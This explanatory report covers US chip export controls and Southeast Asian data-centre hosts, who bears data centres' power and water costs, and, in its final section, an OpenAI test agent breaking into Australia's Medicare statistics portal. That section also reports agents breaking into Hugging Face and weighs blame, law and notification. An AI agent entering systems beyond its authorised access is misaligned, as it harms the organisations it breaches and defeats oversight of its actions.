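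Malaysia may prefer this division of labour because operators serving Chinese customers would lose more from a government ban than from a reporting duty. If an operator drops a Chinese customer to comply with US law, Malaysian officials can describe it as a business decision. Disclosure also gives Malaysian officials information that Washington would otherwise collect without them. American suppliers must now ask Malaysian data centres about their customers and report many deliveries to BIS, so the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described is stronger here than it was in June. These motives are inferences from what Malaysia did, and it may simply have too few inspectors to check every site itself.

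The US government has threatened host countries as well as companies. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. It may also add foreign organisations to the Entity List, which would require them to have a licence to receive American goods.

Complying with the rule could also expose companies to legal risk in China. After the department issued guidance in May 2025 against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian operator that drops a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS could face the same accusation if it has business in China.

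Instead of renting large amounts of compute in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies can rent small amounts at several sites or use Huawei's chips at home. They may also be able to import some American chips. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing some chip exports to China individually instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The US government has since allowed limited shipments of Nvidia's H200. Chinese companies can therefore sometimes buy the same chips that a Malaysian operator needs a licence to rent to them in large quantities. Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States.

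### Did standing between two powers pay?

The sociologist Georg Simmel wrote in 1908 about the *tertius gaudens*, the third party who benefits from a division between two others. Ronald Burt developed the idea in *Structural Holes* (1992), arguing that a person who connects groups with no direct contact can profit by controlling what passes between them. Foreign policy writers make a related claim about swing states, countries not firmly aligned whose choices can strengthen either side. In 2012 Daniel Kliman and Richard Fontaine named Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey as "global swing states" and urged Washington to court them. Two of the four are now on BIS's list of diversion risks.

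The Southeast Asian hosts did profit from a division, because American controls prevented Chinese companies from buying chips and left them to rent compute instead. Burt's argument also explains why the profit was limited, since a broker loses its advantage when the two sides can find another broker or deal with each other directly.

Suppose a year of rented compute is worth 100 to a Chinese company and costs a Malaysian operator 60 to supply. If there is no other supplier, an even split of the surplus gives a price of 80, and the operator gains 20. If a Thai operator offers the same service for 65, the Chinese company can gain 35 by going to Thailand, which leaves 5 to divide with the Malaysian operator. An even split then gives a price of 62.5 and reduces the Malaysian operator's gain to 2.5. Further competition would push that gain towards zero, unless demand was so high that every data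 centre was full.

The broker also needs both powers to let the business continue. Hosts could not easily replace American chips with Chinese ones. According to CNA's *US warns against use of Huawei Ascend AI chips 'anywhere'*, the May 2025 guidance stated that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere violated US export controls. A Malaysian operator that turned to Huawei would have risked American penalties to use chips that were less capable and in short supply.

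The hosts gained a good deal while Washington tolerated the rentals. The best evidence that they could influence US policy is Washington's decision to drop the Diffusion Rule, which countries had complained would shut them out. But Nvidia and AMD had also lobbied against the rule, and American lawmakers feared it would push buyers towards China, so the hosts' objections may have mattered less than the chipmakers' lost sales.

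They did worse in November. Singapore had joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the date on BIS's announcement of the rule, but the rule still covered it. On 2 December, the law firm Dechert still described the licence requirement as applying to all five countries. Two weeks is too short to judge how BIS will decide applications, and a quick approval for Singtel would make the rule much less damaging to Singapore.

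The UAE obtained better terms for approved organisations after G42 cut its Chinese ties and the country joined the war against Iran. Southeast Asian hosts could also try cutting their Chinese ties in return for better terms, but they would have to give up many of the Chinese customers who made them brokers.

BIS still needs cooperation from Singapore and Malaysia to inspect sites and trace chips. It wanted, for example, to check what had happened to servers after their sale to Megaspeed. Customs records and company investigations therefore give the two governments more promising leverage than their ability to serve Chinese customers. A host government could offer regular inspections in exchange for faster licences for named local companies. It could also withhold cooperation if the licences did not arrive, although BIS might then refuse more of them.

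## Who pays for the electricity and water of data centres serving foreign users

The November rule limits which foreign companies may rent a data centre in Johor, but the site uses local electricity and water whichever company rents it. If the operator pays local utilities less than it costs to serve the site, nearby households and businesses face higher bills or a poorer supply. Ireland, Chile and Malaysia have each had a dispute over such costs.

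### Ireland's grid

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Households used 28% in 2025. Data centres' consumption rose from 1,240 to 7,663 gigawatt-hours over the decade, while that of all other customers grew by only 8%, so data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth in demand. The figures cover every kind of data centre, not just those for AI, and they don't show where the users were. Ireland has about five million people and hosts the European operations of many American technology companies, so much of the data centres' work is probably for users abroad.

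In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid companies to connect a new data centre only if the electricity system could cope with it. The law firm William Fry calls the result a de facto moratorium, although the CRU had rejected a formal one. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, said it was unlikely to offer new connections around Dublin until 2028.

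The CRU replaced this policy in December 2025. New data centres must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum power they can draw from the grid. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) puts the threshold at 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the generation or storage plant must also sell into the wholesale market, so it can supply homes and businesses too.

 

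At least 80% of a new site's annual demand must come from additional renewable projects in the Republic, meaning ones that have not had state support. The CRU gives developers six years to build them. A 100-megawatt site running all year would need about 700 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity. Producing that would take about 267 megawatts of wind capacity, if the wind farms averaged 30% of their maximum output. Because the requirement is measured over a year, the site may run on gas on a still evening.

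In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Irish government moved €50 million a year in electricity network charges from large users, including data centres and manufacturers, to households. The regulator's chair, Aoife MacEvilly, told legislators that large employers had been threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times (2023). The Irish Times' *Families to get refunds following errors on energy bills* (2023) reports that a mistake in applying the measure made customers pay more than intended, and that the regulator promised refunds. The transfer ended in October 2022, according to a minister's answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023).

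The current dispute is over the network plan for 2026–2030. In *Households forced to pay more to subsidise energy bills for big companies*, Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for the Irish opposition party Sinn Féin, objects that household network charges will rise by 15 to 28% while those of extra-large users, such as data centres, fall by 6 to 20%. The CRU's *Price Review Six Impact Analysis Note* (2025), which covers the draft plan, gives two reasons for the difference. Much of the new investment goes into local distribution lines, which affect small users' bills more. Extra-large users' charges had also already risen by 167% between 2020–21 and 2024–25, compared with 35% for households. The following index combines these increases with the draft estimates.

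| Network charges (2020–21 = 100) | 2024–25 | 2029–30, draft estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical household | 135 | 146–164 |
| Typical extra-large user | 267 | 218–258 |

Large users' charges would still rise more than households' over the decade, and Boylan's figures for the final plan give the same result. But the old subsidy was still in force in 2020–21, so large users' charges started artificially low. The index therefore cannot show whether large users now pay the full cost of serving them.

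### Google's data centre in Cerrillos

Google planned a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, during a drought that had already lasted about a decade. The centre would have cooled its servers with groundwater from three wells. Semafor puts the planned use at 7.6 million litres a day, enough for about 45,000 people at 170 litres each.

A regional commission approved the project in February 2020. Fourteen residents and the municipality challenged the approval in court, citing the water supply and air quality. In February 2022, while the case was pending, Google proposed air cooling, which would remove the need for groundwater. The municipality and thirteen of the residents then withdrew from the case, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits.

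One resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued with her claim. The ruling by Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court in Santiago, records the project owner's argument that she lacked a direct interest, partly because she had moved to another district. The court partly upheld her claim on 26 February 2024. It examined the original design despite the proposed change and found that officials had not properly ruled out serious harm to the aquifer. Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) reports that Google had to revise its application to account for climate change. Google instead abandoned the permit process that September and said it would start again with an air-cooled design, according to Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact*.

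Google's concession protected the aquifer, but air cooling generally uses more electricity, so some of the burden would move to the grid. Other cooling designs can also save water. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 H100 chips in the United Arab Emirates would use 34.3 million litres of water a year with evaporative cooling, but only 0.57 million if the hardware were immersed in a cooling liquid. The gap is large enough to suggest that water use depends heavily on which cooling system the operator chooses.

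### Water and power in Johor

Johor's data-centre boom began partly because Singapore, across the strait, paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 to limit their use of land and power. Most official figures on the resulting demand for water are for the amounts developers have applied for. In 2025 Malaysia's water regulator said that about 100 proposed data centres, many of them in Johor, had asked for roughly 800 million litres a day, while only about 140 million were available. Some of these projects may never be built, and developers often ask for more than they will use.

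In 2024 the mayor of Johor Bahru, the state capital, said that Johor did not have enough water and power, and that investment should not come at the expense of residents' needs. That year the state set up a committee to vet data centres, and it rejected about 30% of applications in the first months. In November 2025 a state official said that Johor would stop approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres because they used too much water. But the industry's tiers measure how well a site keeps running when equipment fails, so a limit on water use would address the problem more directly.

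Johor has also pushed operators to use recycled water, and some, including the Australian company AirTrunk, have agreed to cool their servers with treated wastewater. This eases the pressure on drinking water, but someone still has to pay for the treatment plant and pipes. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a new electricity tariff that analysts expected to raise large data centres' bills by 10 to 14%.

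### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that the people who cause a harm and the people who suffer it can often settle the matter themselves. In one of his examples, an English court ordered a confectioner to stop using machinery that disturbed the doctor next door. Coase pointed out that the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to put up with the noise if the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor. Had the court ruled the other way, the doctor could have paid the confectioner to stop if quiet was worth more than the machinery.

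Suppose water cooling saves a data centre €5 million a year compared with air cooling, but costs residents €8 million in lost water. If the residents have the right to the water, the operator would have to pay them at least €8 million to use it, so the operator chooses air cooling. If the operator has the right, the residents could pay it €6 million to switch to air cooling, and both sides would be better off. The operator uses air cooling in both cases, but in the second the residents pay for it. Coase's result concerns efficiency, meaning the highest total value, and not whether that value is divided fairly.

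Foreign users don't need to take part in this bargain, because their payments for the service already determine how much the operator can afford to offer the residents.

Coase's argument requires clear rights and low bargaining costs, and he stressed that these costs are often too high. Cerrillos came fairly close to his model at first, since a small group with a legal claim obtained a redesign and most of its members withdrew. But the rights were unclear. Google held rights to the wells, while the residents relied on a constitutional right to an environment free of pollution, and the two sides disagreed over whether Fuentes could sue. She also refused to withdraw, so the case continued despite a deal with nearly everyone else.

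### Why the parties rarely reach a bargain

Spreading a cost over many people gives each of them little reason to fight it. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours:

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh = 876 GWh

If a data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts pays €10 per megawatt-hour less than the network costs it causes, other customers pay an extra €8.76 million a year. That is roughly €4.40 for each of Ireland's two million or so households. This is too little for a household to hire a lawyer over, and each household would gain from a successful campaign whether or not it had contributed. The same shortfall per megawatt-hour across all the electricity that Irish data centres used in 2025 would be about €77 million, or €38 per household. The €10 is an assumption, and the real shortfall could be higher, lower or negative.

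It would be hard to replace that assumption with a measured figure. Irish suppliers' records don't classify data centres separately, so the CSO has to identify them through name searches, industry reports and checks on large customers. Even a perfect list would not show how much of their electricity serves AI rather than other computing, or foreign users rather than Irish ones. A typical household's network charges rose by about €41 a year from October 2026, according to the CRU, but the increase also pays for renewable connections and a more reliable grid.

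Confidentiality adds to the problem, because residents cannot judge what to ask for if they don't know how much water a site will use. In 2021, officials in The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret. The records they eventually released showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

Competition to host data centres weakens the governments that could bargain for residents. Ireland introduced its 2009 subsidy in response to companies' threats to leave, and Johor gained from Singapore's pause on new data centres. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead companies to move computing abroad.

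An AI data centre operator's threat to leave over a charge of €10 per megawatt-hour would not be very credible. Over twelve years the charge would total about €105 million before discounting, or roughly 1% of the $10 billion lifetime value that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a 100-megawatt American site. By their figures, a three-month delay would cost the operator more. A host with a ready grid connection could therefore charge for it and still attract operators. Ordinary cloud data centres earn less per megawatt, so the charge would matter more to them.

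### Ways to charge a data centre

Connection charges make the operator pay for the lines and substations it needs. Australia's energy regulator took this approach in its latest decisions for the state of Victoria and said they would help ensure that data centres were "paying their own way", as ESD News' *AER makes final revenue decisions for Victorian DNSPs* reports. These upfront charges don't cover the risk that a utility expands the wider grid for demand that never arrives. Ohio addresses this risk by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, according to Faivre and Cen. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 still pays for 85.

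Ireland's requirement for on-site or nearby generation reduces the risk of shortages, and the operator can sell the power. But gas plants add emissions, and batteries run down during a long shortage. The site also still needs the network unless it runs off-grid.

Water charges can encourage recycling and more efficient cooling. At an assumed price of $2 per cubic metre, Google would have paid about $5.5 million a year for water under the original Cerrillos design. A rich company might pay rather than use less water, which would raise money but would not refill an aquifer. In a drought, a limit on withdrawals protects residents more reliably than a charge.

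Taxes can raise money for people who bear the costs even when officials cannot trace each cost to a particular site. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity use encourages efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages companies to forecast their needs accurately. They describe a tax approved by Virginia's legislators as apparently the first in the United States tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In 2022, Irish ministers considered how much a similar surcharge would raise. According to an answer published by the Oireachtas (2022), €10 per megawatt-hour would have raised €39.9 million on the previous year's consumption, but singling out one industry could break EU rules on state aid.

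A host could also ask for computing capacity. A new 100-megawatt AI site is estimated to bring in nearly $200 million a month in revenue, so less than 0.5% of its capacity would be worth as much as the €8.76 million in the example. Universities and hospitals could use this capacity, and the host would become slightly less dependent on buying compute abroad. But the benefit would go to different people from those who pay the higher bills, and the operator's home government could still restrict access.

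### Tax revenue, jobs and clean power

The industry replies that hosts gain more than they lose. Ireland is its best example on tax, since ten companies, mostly American multinationals, pay more than half of the country's corporation tax. But much of that revenue comes from profits that companies book in Ireland, often by holding intellectual property there, which they can do without running servers in the country. Data centres may help keep such companies in Ireland, but nobody has shown how much of the revenue depends on the centres.

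The evidence on permanent jobs is weaker. Syed and colleagues cite a $300 million American investment in African data centres that created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs, or one job for every $3 million. Construction and local suppliers provide more work, though much of it ends when the building is finished.

Large customers can also lower other people's bills, because they share the fixed costs of the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that American states with faster growth in demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in electricity prices. But growth can raise bills once the grid runs out of spare capacity and needs new lines and power stations. Faivre and Cen report that a utility in Ohio told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from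 data centres.

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that governments will build more wind and solar because they want secure domestic AI. A data centre can help a developer borrow money for a wind farm by signing a long contract to buy its power. Ireland's rule makes it harder for operators to take credit for existing projects, but it cannot guarantee that every new wind farm adds to the total supply of clean power. If planning permission or grid connections are scarce, a project built for a data centre may replace one that would have supplied households.

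### Could the users' governments pay?

No host state is publicly known to have asked a foreign government to pay for the electricity or water used to serve that government's residents. The simplest alternative is to charge the operator and let it pass the cost on to customers. Foreign users then pay without a treaty, and the host doesn't need to know who they are. If the operator charges the same price everywhere, local customers also pay part of the cost, but foreign customers pay most of it if most customers are abroad.

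A government that reserves capacity in another country could pay directly for the electricity and water it uses there. Just Security describes a framework that France and the UAE signed in February 2025 for a 1-gigawatt data centre in France to serve the UAE, with joint investment of up to $50 billion. The detailed contracts for such a project could require a contribution to the grid and limit water use.

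The EU already divides the cost of some power lines between countries. For the Celtic Interconnector, a cable between Ireland and France, regulators assigned 65% of the cost to Ireland and 35% to France, and the EU contributed a grant of about €530 million. Ireland could argue that countries should also share the cost of grid upgrades for data centres that serve the rest of Europe. It would need better evidence of who benefits, because data centre operators rarely publish where their users are, whereas the power crossing a cable is metered.

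Singapore pays Johor for water under a 1962 agreement that lets it draw up to 250 million gallons a day until 2061, at 3 Malaysian sen (less than one US cent) per thousand gallons. Malaysia has long sought a higher price, but Singapore maintains that Malaysia lost its right to a review in 1987. If Johor asked Singapore to help pay for data centres that serve Singaporean users, Johor would have good reason to insist on a payment that rises with the cost of water and power.

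## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal and the question of blame

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to files behind an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in a series of steps, such as searching the web and opening documents. Irish and Malaysian residents may pay for data centres that serve people abroad, but in this case an American company's experiment harmed an Australian public agency that had no part in it.

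### What the agent reached and who knew

The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent first failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute, then got into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. It dates the access to early on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

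OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing old test runs. It did the review after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the portal's weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time.

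| Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery (18 June to 11 August) | 54 days |
| From the discovery to the email (11 August to 10 September) | 30 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office (10 to 19 September) | 9 days |
| From the prime minister's office to the public (19 to 24 September) | 5 days |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports an 84-day delay, which is made up of the first two periods. Apparently nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia noticed the access during the first 54 days, and OpenAI knew about it for only the last 30.

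The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. OpenAI said in its email that its review had also found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent read.

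The full extent of the activity is also unclear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had acknowledged activity on at least five Australian government sites and notified more than 100 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a sixth site. Activity on a site does not necessarily mean a break-in, and little is public about what the agents did on most of the sites.

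### Four candidates for blame

OpenAI is most directly responsible. It chose the task, ran an agent without the usual safeguards, let it reach the open internet and took a month to report what it found.

The United States, as OpenAI's home state, could have required safer testing. The state that hosted the servers could in principle have done so too, but public accounts don't give their location. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so a third country may have hosted the test without its government knowing.

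Services Australia ran a portal with a weakness and did not detect the agent. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office had found the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to ten of the office's recommendations. In 2026 the government told its agencies to fix long-neglected security basics because frontier AI was shortening the time attackers need, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports.

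| Party | What Australia asked for publicly | What it had obtained by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An explanation and faster, more direct notice | An apology, technical information and a promise of immediate notice in future |
| United States | No known demand | Nothing known |
| State hosting the servers, if not the United States | No known demand | Nothing known |
| Services Australia | An explanation of why it missed the agent | Repairs to the portal, and a review whose findings are unpublished |

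OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon said the company was checking tests of its agents going back to November 2025 and would monitor the training of new models more closely.

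Australia has not punished OpenAI. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story reposted by HeadTopics. The story also says the agent broke no current law, but other accounts do not confirm this. Unauthorised computer access is usually an offence only if a person intended the access, and OpenAI says it did not.

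On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A prosecutor would then have to examine the company's precautions instead of its intentions. Australia already has such an offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

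Canberra had reasons not to make a claim against Washington. The two governments were already at odds over Australia's rules for American technology companies, including its ban on social media for children under 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia also wants American AI investment, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States five days after announcing its response to the breach. These motives are inferred, and Canberra could also have stayed silent because its legal case was weak.

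### When a state answers for a private company

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's conduct is normally not attributable to a state. The main exceptions are when the company exercises government powers, when it acts under the state's instructions or control, and when the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

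In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for all their abuses. To be responsible, it would have needed effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. On the public facts, OpenAI ran its test for its own purposes. Even if American officials had previewed the model, they would not have controlled its search for Australian medical statistics.

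A state can still breach a duty of its own by failing to take reasonable care over what private parties do on its territory. Lawyers call this due diligence, and they usually start with two old cases.

In the first, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington state. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It ordered limits on the smelter's emissions, and Canada paid compensation. But Canada had agreed beforehand to take responsibility for the damage, which makes the case a weaker precedent against a state that denies liability. The United States brought the claim, so it would be awkward for it to reject the principle outright.

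The Corfu Channel case added a requirement of knowledge. Mines in Albanian waters struck two British warships in 1946 and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice found in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The court said that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because that control can make direct proof impossible for the victim. Australia would face a similar problem, since OpenAI holds the logs of what its agent did.

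No public evidence shows that the US government knew about the Medicare access before Australia did. In June, it could also have argued that it had little warning, because OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face until July. That defence would be weaker if a similar incident happened today. The US government also could not easily claim that it was unable to act. Six days before the agent entered the portal, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models from foreign users, and the company complied the same evening.

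### What is disputed for AI

Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of experts agreed in 2015 that states "should not knowingly allow" the use of their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary norm. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have since doubted that a binding rule specific to cyberspace exists. Australia's published position is that a state should take reasonable steps to stop such an act if it knows about it and can stop it. Read strictly, this position helps Australia little here, because an accident in a private company's test may not be an internationally wrongful act.

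In 2001 the commission also adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm. Under these, a state should require authorisation for hazardous activities, have the risks assessed, and notify other states of an emergency "without delay". The articles cover activities on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, so OpenAI's renting of servers abroad would not by itself exempt the United States. The commission's 2006 principles on allocating the loss recommend prompt and adequate compensation. They also recommend that the operator be liable even if it was not at fault, with insurance or industry funds as backing. Neither text is a treaty, although some of the articles on prevention reflect customary law.

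Both texts cover only significant harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences". The commission had in mind harms such as chemical leaks and dam failures. A lawyer could argue that the texts would cover an agent that shut down a hospital's power, because patients would suffer physically even though the cause was software. An opponent could reply that the commission deliberately left out harm that spreads through economic or informational channels, and that governments have never agreed to extend the rules. The agent's reading of aggregate health statistics probably falls outside both texts on either view, since the consequences were neither physical nor, on present evidence, significant.

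Even a state that accepted the duty could dispute what reasonable care requires. Engineers know from long experience how much sulphur a smelter emits and how to filter it, but there is no comparable agreement on how closely a company should isolate an agent in training, or how often it should search billions of old test runs for accidents.

Services Australia's weaknesses could reduce what Australia recovered for a breach by another state, but they would not excuse the breach. Under the articles on state responsibility, a tribunal considers the injured state's negligence when it decides reparation.

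### The politics of avoiding blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. His eight strategies for avoiding blame include keeping an issue off the agenda, redefining it, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat and joining a popular cause late. Companies, which have customers and regulators instead of voters, also lose more from a scandal than they gain from a quiet success.

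OpenAI's month of silence could have been an attempt to keep the issue off the agenda. Its email also described a "security vulnerability", which drew attention to Australia's flaw more than to the company's conduct. OpenAI said it had spent the month "validating and investigating the facts". This explanation has some support, because the company had to sort through a huge number of runs and notify many organisations. Australia had also failed to detect the breach, so OpenAI could have hidden it by saying nothing, but the company reported it voluntarily.

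The choice of mailbox is harder to defend. Altman had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, although it is not public whether Altman knew about the breach by then. OpenAI also had working contacts in Canberra. An email released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that an OpenAI representative sent draft publicity to a group of federal officials the evening before an event in December 2025. OpenAI's security team may have followed routine, since security researchers normally report flaws to mailboxes like the one it used, but those researchers are not usually reporting a break-in by their own employer's software.

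At the hearing, Kwon accepted that the response was "not good enough" and supported mandatory reporting. He also called the breach "not super sophisticated", which implies that the portal was easy to enter, and said that safety would take "a collective effort", which makes others share responsibility for it in future. Both statements may be true. OpenAI also conceded little by supporting a new law that the government was already likely to pass.

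Australian ministers also had blame to avoid. They spoke of a "rogue AI agent" and criticised OpenAI's delay, which drew attention away from an agency's failure to notice the intrusion and from the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and Services Australia took part in the review of its own incident. Ministers may have had a sound reason for secrecy, since details of the weakness could help other attackers.

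The word "rogue" suited both sides because it draws attention away from the people who set up the test and maintained the portal, and towards software, which cannot pay compensation or answer questions. Weaver's theory helps explain these choices, but to establish motive, investigators would need OpenAI's internal messages between 11 August and 10 September.

### Who must be told, and how soon

Australia already requires operators of some critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. AI developers had no equivalent duty. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify their agents' victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that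 would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator with the power to impose penalties.

If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the access. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long discovery takes, and it may discourage developers from looking. OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. A developer that never searched would save that money and never trigger the duty to report. The law would therefore need to require monitoring as well as reports.

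The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use information that victims of cyberattacks volunteer. Such protections would make disclosure less risky for developers. Too much protection would let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting quickly, so the government could protect the report itself while still punishing the company for poor precautions proved with other evidence.

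California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days. The state's definition of such an incident mainly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare access probably falls outside it. Developers also send these reports to a state office, not to foreign victims.

Nuclear safety offers a model for notice between governments. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By that autumn, states had adopted a convention that requires a government to report such accidents at once to the countries they may affect, even if a private company ran the plant. Each party must also name a contact point that others can reach at any time, which would have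 solved the problem of the mailbox. Sweden could measure the fallout itself, but Services Australia did not notice the agent for 84 days, so victims of AI incidents may depend much more on the sender's honesty.

### Evidence and compensation

Australia can examine its own servers, but it needs OpenAI's records to learn what instructions the agent had, what it copied and whether it visited other sites. OpenAI offered briefings and supporting evidence, but this lets the company choose what investigators see. A regulator with legal powers could demand more. Canada's privacy commissioner investigated OpenAI under Canadian law and published an account of how the company trained its models. A treaty with the United States, in force since 2024, lets Australian police seek some data directly from American technology companies in serious criminal cases. The treaty was designed mainly for customers'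 communications, so it may not cover a developer's internal test logs. The police also had no open case.

Australia's proposed regulator would be able to evaluate models independently, which could help prevent future incidents. But investigators of a past incident need the original logs, so a rule requiring developers to keep records of agents' activity for a fixed period would be a cheap and useful addition.

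No public account mentions compensation. The largest loss is probably the time officials spent investigating and repairing the portal. Canada claimed similar costs after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over the north of the country in 1978. It asked for about C$6 million towards finding and removing the debris, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. A settlement like this allows two governments to compromise on money without resolving who was at fault.

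Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, the launching state is liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault, even if a private company owned the object. A similar rule for AI would spare victims arguments over attribution and due diligence. The United States would have little reason to accept such a rule, because it hosts most of the world's AI compute and would face most of the claims. Liability for developers, as in the 2006 principles, is more realistic. A country with a large market can impose it alone, and Australia has some leverage over companies that want to build data centres there. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the breach increased scrutiny of data-centre approvals.

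### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, a day after Albanese's announcement, the United States said it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. They also agreed to hold talks that Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

Such a channel could matter most when an accident looks like an attack. If Chinese officials found an American agent inside a ministry's network, they would at first have little way to tell a failed test from espionage. A quick message from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But a government caught spying would send the same message, so China would want evidence, such as the agent's instructions and logs. The United States would hesitate to share these because they might reveal how capable the model was. The two sides could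 ask neutral monitors to check the records, as EU monitors checked gas flows between Russia and Ukraine in 2009.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

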